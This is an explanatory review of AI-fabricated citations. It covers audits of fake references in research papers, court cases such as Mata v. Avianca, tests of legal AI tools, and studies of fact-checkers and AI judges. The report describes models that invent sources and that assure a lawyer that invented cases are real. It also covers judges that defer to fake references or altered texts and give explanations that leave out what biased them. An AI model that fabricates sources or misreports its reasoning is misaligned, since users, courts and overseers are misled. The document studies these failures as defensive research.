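The audits found more fake references each year, although newer models produce fewer. Timing partly explains this. Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025 and Topaz and colleagues' in February 2026, while the newest models that Queen and Zou tested came out in September 2026. Papers also take months to reach print, and authors may keep using an older or free model after better ones appear. If more authors use AI, the total number of fake references can also rise even if each request produces fewer.

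Authors also use AI for more than literature reviews. One psychologist whose paper contained false references told Retraction Watch that she had stored her real sources in a reference manager, but that each round of AI-assisted redrafting added invented ones. She deleted some, kept others to verify later, and says she then accidentally submitted the wrong draft. Queen and Zou's test would not capture this kind of error because it involves writing a new review rather than revising a text that already has references.

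Neither audit covers papers written with late-2026 models, so it is too early to say whether the number of fake references in print has begun to fall.

### One or two fakes among real references

Zhao and colleagues found that fake references are spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few. On arXiv, the share of papers in which at least half the references matched nothing rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share in which some but no more than a tenth matched nothing rose by 3.6 points. The pattern was similar in the other three repositories. Topaz and colleagues found an average of 1.4 fake references per affected paper, although in one paper 18 of the 30 references were fake.

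Because the fakes are scattered across papers rather than bunched in a few, an editor who picks whole papers at random and looks up every reference is more likely to find some. But scattering makes them harder to find for a reviewer who looks up only a few references in each paper. Suppose a paper has 40 references and the reviewer checks five. If one is fake, the chance of finding it is 12.5 percent, and if two are fake, the chance of finding at least one is 24 percent. Most such reviewers will find that all five references are genuine and trust the rest of the list.

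The editor could also search where fakes are more common. Zhao and colleagues found higher rates in papers by small teams. On arXiv, affected papers had senior authors with 62 percent fewer earlier publications than those on comparable papers, though in PubMed Central the difference was only 27 percent. Journal rank is a poorer guide, because rates were clearly lower in the top tenth of journals and clearly higher in the bottom tenth but showed no steady trend in between.

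The scattering also limits what the audits can show about coherent fabrication. The parts of a fake reference fit together, and its title usually fits the sentence that cites it, but the rest of the paper doesn't have to depend on it. The recommendation in the council's report, by contrast, depends on the invented study.

### What a quick look can miss

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examines how 100 fake references passed for real ones. The fake references came from 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, which sells AI-text detectors, had found them by scanning 4,841 of the conference's papers. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

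A hurried reviewer might check only whether a title sounds right for the field. One reference cited "EST: Event spatio-temporal transformer for object recognition with event cameras", a plausible title for a computer vision paper, but the conference named in the reference published no such paper. By Ansari's count, 64 of the 100 references had an invented title that suited its subject.

Other reviewers might look for familiar names. One reference listed nine power-system researchers who had written a paper together in 2020, but it gave the wrong title, volume, issue and page numbers. A reviewer who knew of their collaboration might well have accepted the reference without checking those details.

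Clicking on a link takes slightly more effort, and a fake reference can pass that check too. One reference to a paper on "few-shot learning" had a valid arXiv identifier that led to a paper with a different title and authors. Ansari found this fault in 33 of the references.

These quick checks fail because each looks at only one field. In a fake reference, the title, authors and link can each look right, and the link can even work, although no single paper has all three. Comparing the title and authors with the linked paper would expose the mismatch, and so would searching for the title in an index.

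Ansari reports that all 100 references combined several faults, and argues that this explains why peer review missed them. The evidence is weak. Ansari did all the coding alone and gave every reference both a primary and a secondary fault, which guaranteed the 100 percent figure. The categories also overlap, since a wholly invented reference will nearly always have an invented title.

The sample is also limited to fakes that reviewers missed and GPTZero's search exposed, so it can't show whether reviewers catch simpler fakes more often. Some of the examples are only partly invented. One cites a real paper on reasoning in language models, which a reader could still find, but leaves out two of its authors, adds another and names the wrong conference. The study is more useful as a catalogue of ways a reference can look right than as a test of which ones get past reviewers.

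Someone who knows the literature well can spot a fake reference at once. Nature (2026) describes how the researcher Guillaume Cabanac found a citation of his own work and immediately suspected AI. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but the reference listed the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. Few reviewers know more than a handful of the papers in a reference list that well.

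Fake references also differ from real ones in ways that show up only in large samples. Zhao and colleagues found that the authors they named were 22 percent less likely to match a real researcher. When the names did match, they tended to belong to prominent researchers, with 69 percent more publications than the authors in comparable real references. A famous name makes a reference more believable, and it may also make the error more consistent, as it did for some of the invented titles Agrawal and colleagues tested.

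### Did anybody check?

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. They also located the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references remained. Journals had presumably sent most of these papers to reviewers and editors before publishing them.

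These figures don't measure how hard the fakes were to recognise. An 85 percent survival rate could mean that reviewers looked up 15 percent of the references and caught every fake among them, or that they looked up every reference and caught only 15 percent of the fakes. The remedy is to check more references in the first case and to find a better way of checking in the second.

The available evidence favours the first explanation. Two of the NeurIPS references contained placeholder text, and one of these gave the authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others" and the link as "to be updated". Anyone who read that entry carefully would have seen that it was unfinished, yet it reached the published paper. ArXiv's moderators do not routinely check reference lists, so most of the fakes they stopped were in papers they rejected for other reasons. The estimated rate of invented references in rejected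 papers was 2.2 percent in August 2025, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones.

Limited survey evidence also suggests that researchers and reviewers often do not check references carefully. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, describes a survey of 97 researchers from *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invented citations in computing. In the survey, 41.5 percent said they copied ready-formatted references into their papers without checking them. About 77 percent of those who answered as reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80 percent said they had never suspected a fake one.

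Linardon and colleagues found errors in 45 percent of GPT-4o's real references, most often in the DOI. Neither audit measured how often ordinary mistakes, such as wrong years and misspelt names, survive from preprint to journal. If that rate is also about 85 percent, invented references are no harder to catch than isolated errors.

Publishers have also been slow to act on fake references that others found. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers. According to the University of Eastern Finland, some of the invented references had already spread to other articles and to systematic reviews that guide medical care.

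### Automatic checks and contaminated indexes

Since an index can expose most fakes, publishers could have software look up every reference when an author submits a paper. Topaz and colleagues recommend this and showed it is feasible by checking 97.1 million references automatically. Ansari proposes that the software check whether the paper exists, whether the authors, title, venue and date all belong to it, and whether any link leads to it. Checking only whether the title exists would miss a real title with the wrong authors.

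The main difficulty is false alarms. Indexes leave out many books, reports and articles in languages other than English, and software can misread a title. Before turning to Google Scholar, Zhao and colleagues could not match 1.54 percent of the references they had collected. Suppose a journal's checker flags references at that rate and 0.27 percent of its references are fake, as in PubMed Central in August 2025. Even if the checker catches every fake, only about one in six flagged references will be fake. An editor can't reject papers on that basis, so someone has to check each flag. GPTZero had people confirm every fake its software found in NeurIPS papers.

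Searching a broader index reduces false alarms, but it can also miss fakes. Google Scholar includes works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, which it marks as citations. A nonexistent work can therefore get an entry if several papers cite it. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay discusses one that had 43 citations. Its supposed authors had written on similar subjects, but not that paper. Tay cautions that such "ghost references" existed before language models, so the entry may have started as a human mistake.

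Zhao and colleagues found a steep increase since 2024 in references that match no real publication but already appear on Google Scholar as citations. They accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited a work with the same title, so they would have counted a fake as real if it had spread widely enough. This is one reason to think their total is too low.

Google Scholar builds a citation-only entry from reference lists like the one the reviewer wants to check, so the entry is not an independent record. Its 43 citations resemble Lewis's witnesses after they have copied from one another. A reviewer can avoid this problem by looking for the paper itself, on the publisher's site or in the journal issue that supposedly contains it.

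Models can also learn fake references from published papers. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS references, an invented paper on estimating depth from images, to an early version of another group's preprint. The group had removed it in later versions. Ansari suggests that a model learned the reference from that preprint and repeated it. But the NeurIPS authors could have copied it themselves, as researchers often do with references. If models do learn fakes this way, several may give the same false reference, and then asking a second model would be little help.

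### Real papers that do not support the claim

A model that searches the web before it answers has less need to invent papers, but it can still cite real ones for claims they do not support. These citations pass every automatic check described above because the title, authors, journal and link are all genuine. Zhao and colleagues describe them as more common than invented citations and harder to detect. Their audit could not count them because it compared titles and did not examine what the papers say.

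*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a study by Wu and colleagues (2025), which tested seven models and found that 50 to 90 percent of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support. The percentages for whole responses are higher partly because a single unsupported statement keeps a response from being fully supported. For example, if each statement had an independent 10 percent chance of being unsupported, about 65 percent of ten-statement responses would contain at least one.

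Van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internals of a model that receives retrieved passages along with the question. They found that what leads the model to cite a passage is separable from whether its statement came from that passage, so a correctly formatted citation is not evidence that the model took the claim from the cited paper.

One possible remedy is to make a model quote the exact words that support each claim. Software can then confirm that the words appear in the source, and a reader can judge the quotation without searching the whole paper. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested this with clinical claims. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini supplied genuine quotations for 99.1 percent of its claims, but only 78.3 percent had enough quoted evidence to meet the study's strict standard. For the older GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 36.3 and 13.2 percent.

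For about a fifth of GPT-5 mini's claims, the quotation was real but did not fully establish the claim. The claim could still be true, since another passage might establish it. But a reader who saw an exact quotation from a real paper would have little reason to be suspicious, and quotations impressed many people in Si and colleagues' experiment.

To catch these errors, somebody has to read the source and compare it with the claim, which takes far longer than a title search and may need expert knowledge. An AI system could do some of the reading. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, answered eight questions about articles on the physics of clouds and rain with 86 to 98 percent accuracy. A checker that judged citations this accurately would still make about one to six mistakes in a list of forty.

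## Fake authorities in court: case records and tests of legal research tools

Lawyers support their arguments with earlier court decisions, and they cite published decisions by volume and page. For example, "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 in volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series. Anyone with access to the volume or a database can see which case is there, and the opposing lawyer has a strong motive to check. Many invented cases still end up in court filings, even though this should make them easier to expose than most fabrications.

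### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the case, arguing that he had missed the time limit under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyers replied that the airline's bankruptcy had suspended the time limit, and they cited several decisions in support, most of which ChatGPT had invented. Judge Castel's ruling in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) describes these events.

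Steven Schwartz, who wrote the reply, normally worked in New York's state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He asked ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing, and it answered without citing any cases. He then asked for case law, for specific holdings and for "more cases", and ChatGPT supplied them. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with a docket number and the names of three real judges. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the reply, which they filed on 1 March. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but had read none of the cases.

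Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven by name. The court also searched and could not find several of them. In April it ordered LoDuca to supply copies. Schwartz compiled the texts, and LoDuca submitted them with a statement that they might not be complete but were what an "online database" had made available. The texts of the invented cases were excerpts that ChatGPT had written. LoDuca said he could not find one case, *Zicherman*, which *Varghese* cited as a precedent.

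Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT answered that they were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases. It is unclear when he asked. His statement in May suggested that the answers had reassured him before one of the filings. In June he said he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion that the chatbot was unreliable. Castel treated these conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith.

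The lawyers first admitted on 25 May that the cases were fake, ten weeks after Avianca's lawyers questioned them. Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion.

### How the fabrication came apart

The court found errors in every part of *Varghese* that it checked. The page in the Federal Reporter and the docket number belonged to other cases. The clerk of the appeals court credited with the decision confirmed that nobody named Varghese had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010. One of the three judges listed sat on a different appeals court. Six of the precedents in the text did not exist as cited, and others were real but did not support the points made.

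Checking the invented decisions for internal consistency would also have worked. *Varghese* begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and then becomes a claim by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as a precedent. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish" and found that reading just the opening passages would have exposed it.

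Neither lawyer in *Mata* seems to have read the excerpts carefully, so the case doesn't show that a coherent fabrication can survive a careful reading. The excerpts were convincing at a glance, and Schwartz later listed the case captions, the judges' names and the detailed facts as reasons he had trusted them. ChatGPT wrote them in early 2023, and a newer model would probably make fewer mistakes about who the plaintiff was.

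The case also shows how someone can explain away a failed external check. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* himself and found nothing. He told the court what he had thought at the time: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed." How much a failed search proves depends on how complete the database is. If it holds a share c of all real cases, a search for a real case fails with probability 1 − c, while a search for a fake always fails. A failed search therefore multiplies the odds that the case is fake by

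1 / (1 − c).

A failed search only doubles the odds that a case is fake if the database holds half of all cases, but raises them a hundredfold if it holds 99 percent. Schwartz's limited database gave him some excuse at first for trusting a case he couldn't find, but a decision with a page number in the Federal Reporter can't be unpublished. That excuse was also gone once Avianca's lawyers and the court had failed to find the decision.

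### Who notices, and how

Judges sometimes notice false citations before the other side does. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania was already drafting an order about false citations in a company's motion when it decided to wait and see whether the opposing lawyers would use false citations too. They did not, and they pointed out that a quotation in the motion did not appear in the cited opinion. In a Delaware case covered in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the court itself discovered the fake authorities.

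A second signature often adds little protection. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers for one company had broken the rules by signing filings with invented or misrepresented authority. A lawyer who signs may assume, as LoDuca did, that a colleague has checked the filing.

Invented cases can also impress the person who has to rule. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a federal court in California had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, to settle a dispute over evidence. He wrote that the authorities in one brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him, so he looked them up and found that two did not exist. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way. When he asked about the two missing cases, the lawyers sent a revised brief that still contained other AI errors. Wilner said he had almost included the fake material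 in an order. But his interest in the cases also led him to discover the problem, much as the details about the silver mine led Yifan to investigate the Wikipedia hoax.

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial judge relied on two nonexistent cases in an order refusing to reopen a divorce. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge to sign. When the wife pointed out the fake cases on appeal, the lawyer replied with a brief containing 11 more citations that were either invented or irrelevant. The appeals court cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

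An order like this could mislead people other than the parties, because a later search for either fake case could turn up a genuine court order that cites it. Rulings that expose fake cases also put the names of those cases on record, as Castel's did for *Varghese*. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases represent such cases. To confirm that a case is real, the reader has to find the decision itself, as with the "ghost references" on Google Scholar.

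### The database of known cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known list of court decisions about AI fabrications. It contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026), and 2,334 by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Of the October total, 1,492 cases were from the United States. People without a lawyer were responsible for 885 of these, and 587 involved lawyers. A separate British list, described in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

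Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on content invented by AI. An accusation from the other side is not normally enough, though the database includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Some entries involve no punishment, since many courts only issue a warning. The database lists the type of party, the AI tool if known, the kind of false material and the outcome. It has no field for who noticed the problem, so it can't show whether opposing lawyers, judges or clerks find the most fakes.

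It also can't show how many fakes go unnoticed. The 2,334 known cases might be 90 percent of about 2,600, or 10 percent of about 23,000. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered", but a low count could also mean that courts miss most of them. One entry from January 2026 suggests they do miss some. The court had not established whether a brief contained invented material, but Charlotin's checking software found at least two examples.

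The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. That is plausible, since Queen and Zou found that recent models rarely invent references, but the latest figures are incomplete. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and late November, but only 117 are listed for the fourth quarter, so some of the additions appear to belong to earlier quarters and the recent totals will probably rise. Decisions also come weeks or months after the filings they discuss.

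The kinds of falsehood in the database also reflect what courts can easily recognise. Among 50 entries dated 9 to 23 January 2026, 47 list at least one invented case. Seventeen list misrepresented material, always together with an invented case or a false quotation. This is probably because a fake case or quotation prompts the court to read the other citations closely, although it may be that AI seldom misrepresents a source without also inventing one. A brief that only misdescribes real cases may never be read that closely. Even if it is, the court may have no reason to suspect AI, since lawyers misdescribed cases before chatbots existed.

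### Real cases with invented holdings

Legal research companies have tried to prevent fabrication by having their AI tools search a database of real documents before answering. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested three such tools in *Hallucination Free?* (2025). They wrote just over 200 questions, including requests for general research, questions about the law in a particular place or time, and questions with a false premise. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or facts, or cited a source that did not support its claims.

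By that definition, the tools hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of their answers, as the UNC Law Library also reports. The rate was about 17 percent for Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, and 33 percent for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. GPT-4, which answered without searching a legal database, hallucinated 43 percent of the time, so searching reduced errors but did not eliminate them. These are not rates of invented cases. Many of the questions were deliberately difficult, so a lawyer's everyday questions might produce fewer errors. The researchers ran their tests in 2024, and the companies have changed their tools since.

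Searching helps least with unsupported citations. A court's *holding* is the point of law it decided. An opinion may also summarise the losing side's argument, describe a rule the court rejects, or discuss a question it leaves open. A tool that finds a sentence in the right opinion can easily misidentify any of these as the holding.

A model may also defer to a document simply because it looks authoritative. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions about European Union law along with legal texts that they had subtly altered, for example by changing the date a rule took effect. The instructions allowed the models to disregard misleading text, but the models tended to follow the altered text even when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. Larger models were more prone to this. An AI reviewer might accept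 a convincing misstatement of a case in a brief for the same reason, although the study did not test this.

False citations in court cases have also been attributed to specialist legal tools. Vaquill reports that a lawyer told a US appeals court in 2026 that Westlaw's CoCounsel had produced a brief with false citations, and that the court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Charlotin lists a California case in which a nonexistent decision came from Bloomberg Law. The judge did not punish the lawyer for relying on it.

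A tool's reputation can also lead lawyers to think that somebody has already checked its output. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes seven nonexistent authorities in eight filings by outside lawyers for State Farm, in a different matter from *Lacey*. The lawyer who used the AI tool mistakenly believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations.

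### Removing the quotation marks

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, November 2026) reports that a Delaware lawyer responded to a complaint about false quotations by deleting the quotation marks. The report is based on two court documents. The earlier one is Will's (2026) order of 1 July in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a dispute over legal costs in Delaware's Court of Chancery.

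According to Will, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed the brief on 22 January. Five days later, the other side pointed out fictitious citations, false quotations and invented legal propositions in it. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used AI to revise the text and had not verified the citations, and he filed a corrected version. It removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. For example, it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the idea that people who manage a company nearly always have financial interests aligned with it. That idea does not appear in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of company money for personal benefit.

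Removing the quotation marks made the false claims harder to check. Anyone with the text of an opinion can search for a quoted sentence and see within seconds that it is missing. Without the quotation marks, the sentence becomes a paraphrase, and a reader has to go through the opinion to find out whether it supports the claim. The lawyer defended the new version by saying that the authorities "are real", but the complaint was that he had described them wrongly. Opposing counsel had to write to the court again to list the remaining misrepresentations.

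On 13 November, the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500. It did not punish his firm because the firm required experienced lawyers to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees, as Brinsa reports. The lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, had left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without checking their work. His clients won the dispute anyway, so the false claims don't seem to have changed the result.

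An Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, involved a similar correction. Lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that the cases were supposed to support, which the court called a coverup, according to Vaquill. The court imposed more than $110,000, the largest sum for a US lawyer in the database. Other corrections add new falsehoods. *ai hallucinations* (Masnick, 2026) describes lawyers whose corrected brief contained more fake cases.

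As with the invented study in the council's report, deleting an invented case is not enough, because the argument built on it may have no other support.

### What a lookup can settle

Courts could use software to check every filing for fake citations. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson at Princeton, tests how well AI models can do this. They took excerpts from real briefs filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used AI, and planted five kinds of error. The test has 1,300 excerpts, including some AI-generated examples.

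The best reported results came from OpenAI's GPT-5 when it could search legal databases and the web repeatedly before giving a verdict. It found 82.8 percent of the errors, nearly 20 percentage points more than without searching. The table shows what it takes to settle each kind of error and how many of each GPT-5 found.

| Error | What settles it | Share found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A database lookup | 100% |
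| The citation leads to a different case | A database lookup | 97.1% |
| The quotation is not in the case | The text of the opinion | 82.6% |
| The case does not support the claim | A reading of the opinion | 84.0% |
| The page number is wrong | The official page numbering | 18.2% |

Using a program to look up every citation nearly solves the problem of invented cases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free program from the Free Law Project, a US non-profit, that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it can't find.

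Someone still has to check each flag. GPT-5 also found more than ten human errors in the original briefs, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659". A lookup can show that this citation leads to the wrong place, but not whether a lawyer mistyped a digit or a model invented the case. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the system flagged correct citations, so it is hard to say how much work it would create for court staff.

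The result for unsupported claims is encouraging, but the checker still missed about 16 percent of them. If a brief contains three such claims and the checker's mistakes are independent, the checker will miss at least one about 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.84³). The researchers also planted the errors themselves, whereas a real brief may exaggerate a holding so slightly that two lawyers would disagree about whether the citation is fair. GPT-5 is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

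Liu and colleagues attribute the low score for page numbers to free databases, which often leave out the official page numbers GPT-5 needed for the check. Many opinions are available only through paid services. A person without a lawyer who can't find a case in a free database therefore has the same problem Schwartz had, not knowing whether the case is fake or just missing. In Canada, a free national database gives access to most court opinions, so courts can reasonably expect people to check whether a case exists.

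Checking can also take longer as models improve. Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of free ChatGPT models to draft legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. The newer models cited more cases per document and chose less familiar ones, so a judge needs more time to check them even if every citation is real. The rate of invented citations fell sharply after GPT-3.5 but then rose again, to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1.

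A brief can still have faults when every case is real and accurately described. A court may have since overturned one of the decisions, and checking for that requires a *citator*, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each case. Hicks also cites research in which the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings or conceded points that their client didn't need to give up. No lookup would catch these omissions and concessions, because the brief contains no false statement to check, so finding them takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

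## Trials of claim-by-claim checking and AI checkers

Many automatic checkers of long AI texts verify each statement separately, just as software that verifies a court brief looks up one citation at a time. *TriQua* (2026), which proposes a refinement of this "decompose-then-verify" approach, calls it the dominant one for long texts. The approach largely ignores how the statements fit together, and researchers have built tests for this weakness. Others have tested AI models that read an answer and judge it directly.

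### Counting supported claims

Sewon Min and colleagues published the best-known version, FActScore, in 2023. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, describe how it scores a biography:

1. A language model splits the biography into *atomic facts*, short sentences that each convey one piece of information.
2. A program retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact.
3. A model reads the passages and decides whether the fact is true.
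4. The score is the number of supported facts divided by the total number of facts.

A biography with a single true sentence would score 100 percent, so later measures also reward coverage. *FactCorrector* (2026) explains one of them, F1@K. F1@K sets a target of K supported facts, calculates the share of that target the text reaches, up to 100 percent, and combines this share with the original score. If K is 20, a text with one supported fact reaches 5 percent of the target.

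This kind of check works well against the invented study in the council's report. In the version with the wrong date, a complete record would support 59 of the report's sixty statements, or 98 percent. If twelve statements in the other version depend on the invented study, Halvorsen and Pryce, that version scores 80 percent. Each invented detail that supports the study lowers the score further, so coherence does not make the fabrication harder to detect with this check.

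The score doesn't distinguish false statements from true ones missing from the source, so a real but obscure local study would also lower it. It also doesn't show that the council's recommendation depends on the unsupported fifth of the report. One variant of FActScore has a model judge whether each claim is true without a source, so this variant can miss falsehoods the model has learned.

### Two people in one biography

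FActScore is based on the assumption that a text is accurate if each of its statements is. Chiang and Lee show how this can fail. Wikipedia has pages for two men called Dick Hanley, a swimmer and a figure in American football. When Chiang and Lee asked Meta's Llama 2 13B for a biography of Dick Hanley, the model combined the two men.

| Statement in the biography | Swimmer's page | Footballer's page |
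|---|---|---|
| Dick Hanley was born in 1936 | Supports it | Does not |
| Dick Hanley died in 1970 | Does not | Supports it |

FActScore accepts a fact if any page supports it, so this biography scores 100 percent. But a reader would wrongly conclude that a swimmer died in his thirties in 1970.

Chiang and Lee's remedy, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the page that best matches the group and checks every fact against that page alone, so only one of the two statements in the table can pass.

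To test the remedy, researchers collected 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia. They gave models five retrieved passages per name and asked for a biography. Hired annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models, and a program scored the same ones.

| Model | FActScore, human | D-FActScore, human | D-FActScore, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 96.3% |
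| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 86.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 88.5% |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on the original measure but lower on the new one. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which kept each fact accurate, but worse at telling different people apart. The automatic version of the new measure also scores too high. Annotators found a 16-point gap between Llama's two scores, while the program calculated a gap of 9.

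The researchers chose names that are easy to confuse, and the models are now old, so these figures don't show how often current models combine facts about two people. The remedy also addresses only one way that true statements can mislead. It would miss Chiang and Lee's example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second doesn't explain the first.

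### True events in a misleading order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested checkers on texts that give false impressions of cause and effect. They took 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, list the events in each. A program shuffled the events, and the model retold them one at a time, as if each had followed the last. In the paper's example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who later goes out with John. Reversing the order makes it seem that Mike was violent because Amy went out with John.

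Checkers then scored the accurate and the reordered summaries against the full source. FActScore had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than guessing. GPT-4o mini scored 0.64 when it read each summary whole. FActScore used the same model in this test, so FActScore's lower score came from splitting the text into facts. GPT-4o mini's whole-summary score fell to 0.59 when only 5 to 15 percent of event pairs were in the wrong order.

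Zheng and colleagues' own method, DoveScore, checks the order of events as well as individual facts. It scored about 0.65, more than 8 points above the earlier claim-by-claim methods but barely better than having the model read the whole summary. However, DoveScore can also show where the problem is.

These tests reverse the usual problem with coherent fabrications. An index would expose the false statements that make up the Halvorsen and Pryce study, but a merged biography or a reordered story can pass every lookup. To catch both, a reviewer has to look up the individual claims and compare the whole argument with its sources.

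### Judges and invented references

Looking up every claim takes time and needs a good source, so developers often ask a model which of two answers is better. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Justice or Prejudice?* that Chen and colleagues showed the same year that invented references could disrupt such judgements. Ye and colleagues built a similar test, in which a model compares two answers before and after a program adds an invented book reference to the worse one. One of their examples cites page 143 of a nonexistent mathematics book to support the claim that 3.11 is greater than 3.8.

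Newer models still have this weakness. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had three models choose between a right and a wrong answer to each of 500 factual questions, so guessing would score 50 percent. In one test, the wrong answers came with invented references. One such answer was that phones die if charged past 100 percent, with a citation to a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al.". In another test, the wrong answers had no references but sounded certain.

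| Judge | Wrong answers sound certain | Wrong answers have invented references | Invented references, judge warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

The researchers also had a model rewrite the right answers to sound casual or unsure, so invented references alone would probably do less damage than these scores suggest. But they did this in both tests, and the judges did far worse when the wrong answers had references. A false claim with an invented source is a small coherent fabrication, and the judges had no record to check the source against.

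The judges were warned that a reference does not make an answer correct and were told to ignore references altogether. The warning helped all three models. But none of the right answers came with real references, so the test can't show whether a warned judge would also discard good evidence.

Asking the judge to review its own verdict helped less than the warning. Of the 106 mistakes Claude had made in the test with invented references, the warning corrected 62 and the review 28. In a typical failure, Claude recognised that the reference was invented and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

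References can also make a model too suspicious. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims, each with a real reference, an invented one or none. Adding an invented reference to a true claim raised every model's error rate, by 3 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Adding one to a false claim lowered the error rates of three models by roughly 7 to 14 points and raised those of three others by up to 5.

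About half of the references came from a different field than the claim, such as a law journal cited for a medical fact, and a careful reader would distrust those too. The journal's prestige made almost no difference. Invented references therefore don't always make models more trusting, and a developer would have to test each model to know which way it errs.

An AI judge's explanation may omit what influenced its verdict. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers labelled answers with details such as whether an expert or an unknown author had written them. GPT-4o favoured answers labelled as an expert's, but neither it nor Google's Gemini ever mentioned the labels when explaining a verdict. Someone who read only the explanations would have seen no sign of this bias.

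False reports of agreement can have a similar effect. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers added statements that most people preferred the wrong answer. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, fell from 73 to 37 percent on one set of questions about human preferences. Reasoning models were less affected on factual questions.

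### When two checkers make the same mistake

A second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. The table gives figures for two checkers that are each wrong about 10 percent of items. The first figure in each cell applies if their errors are independent, and the second if they make exactly the same errors.

| | Checker B right | Checker B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker A right** | 81% / 90% | 9% / 0% |
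| **Checker A wrong** | 9% / 0% | 1% / 10% |

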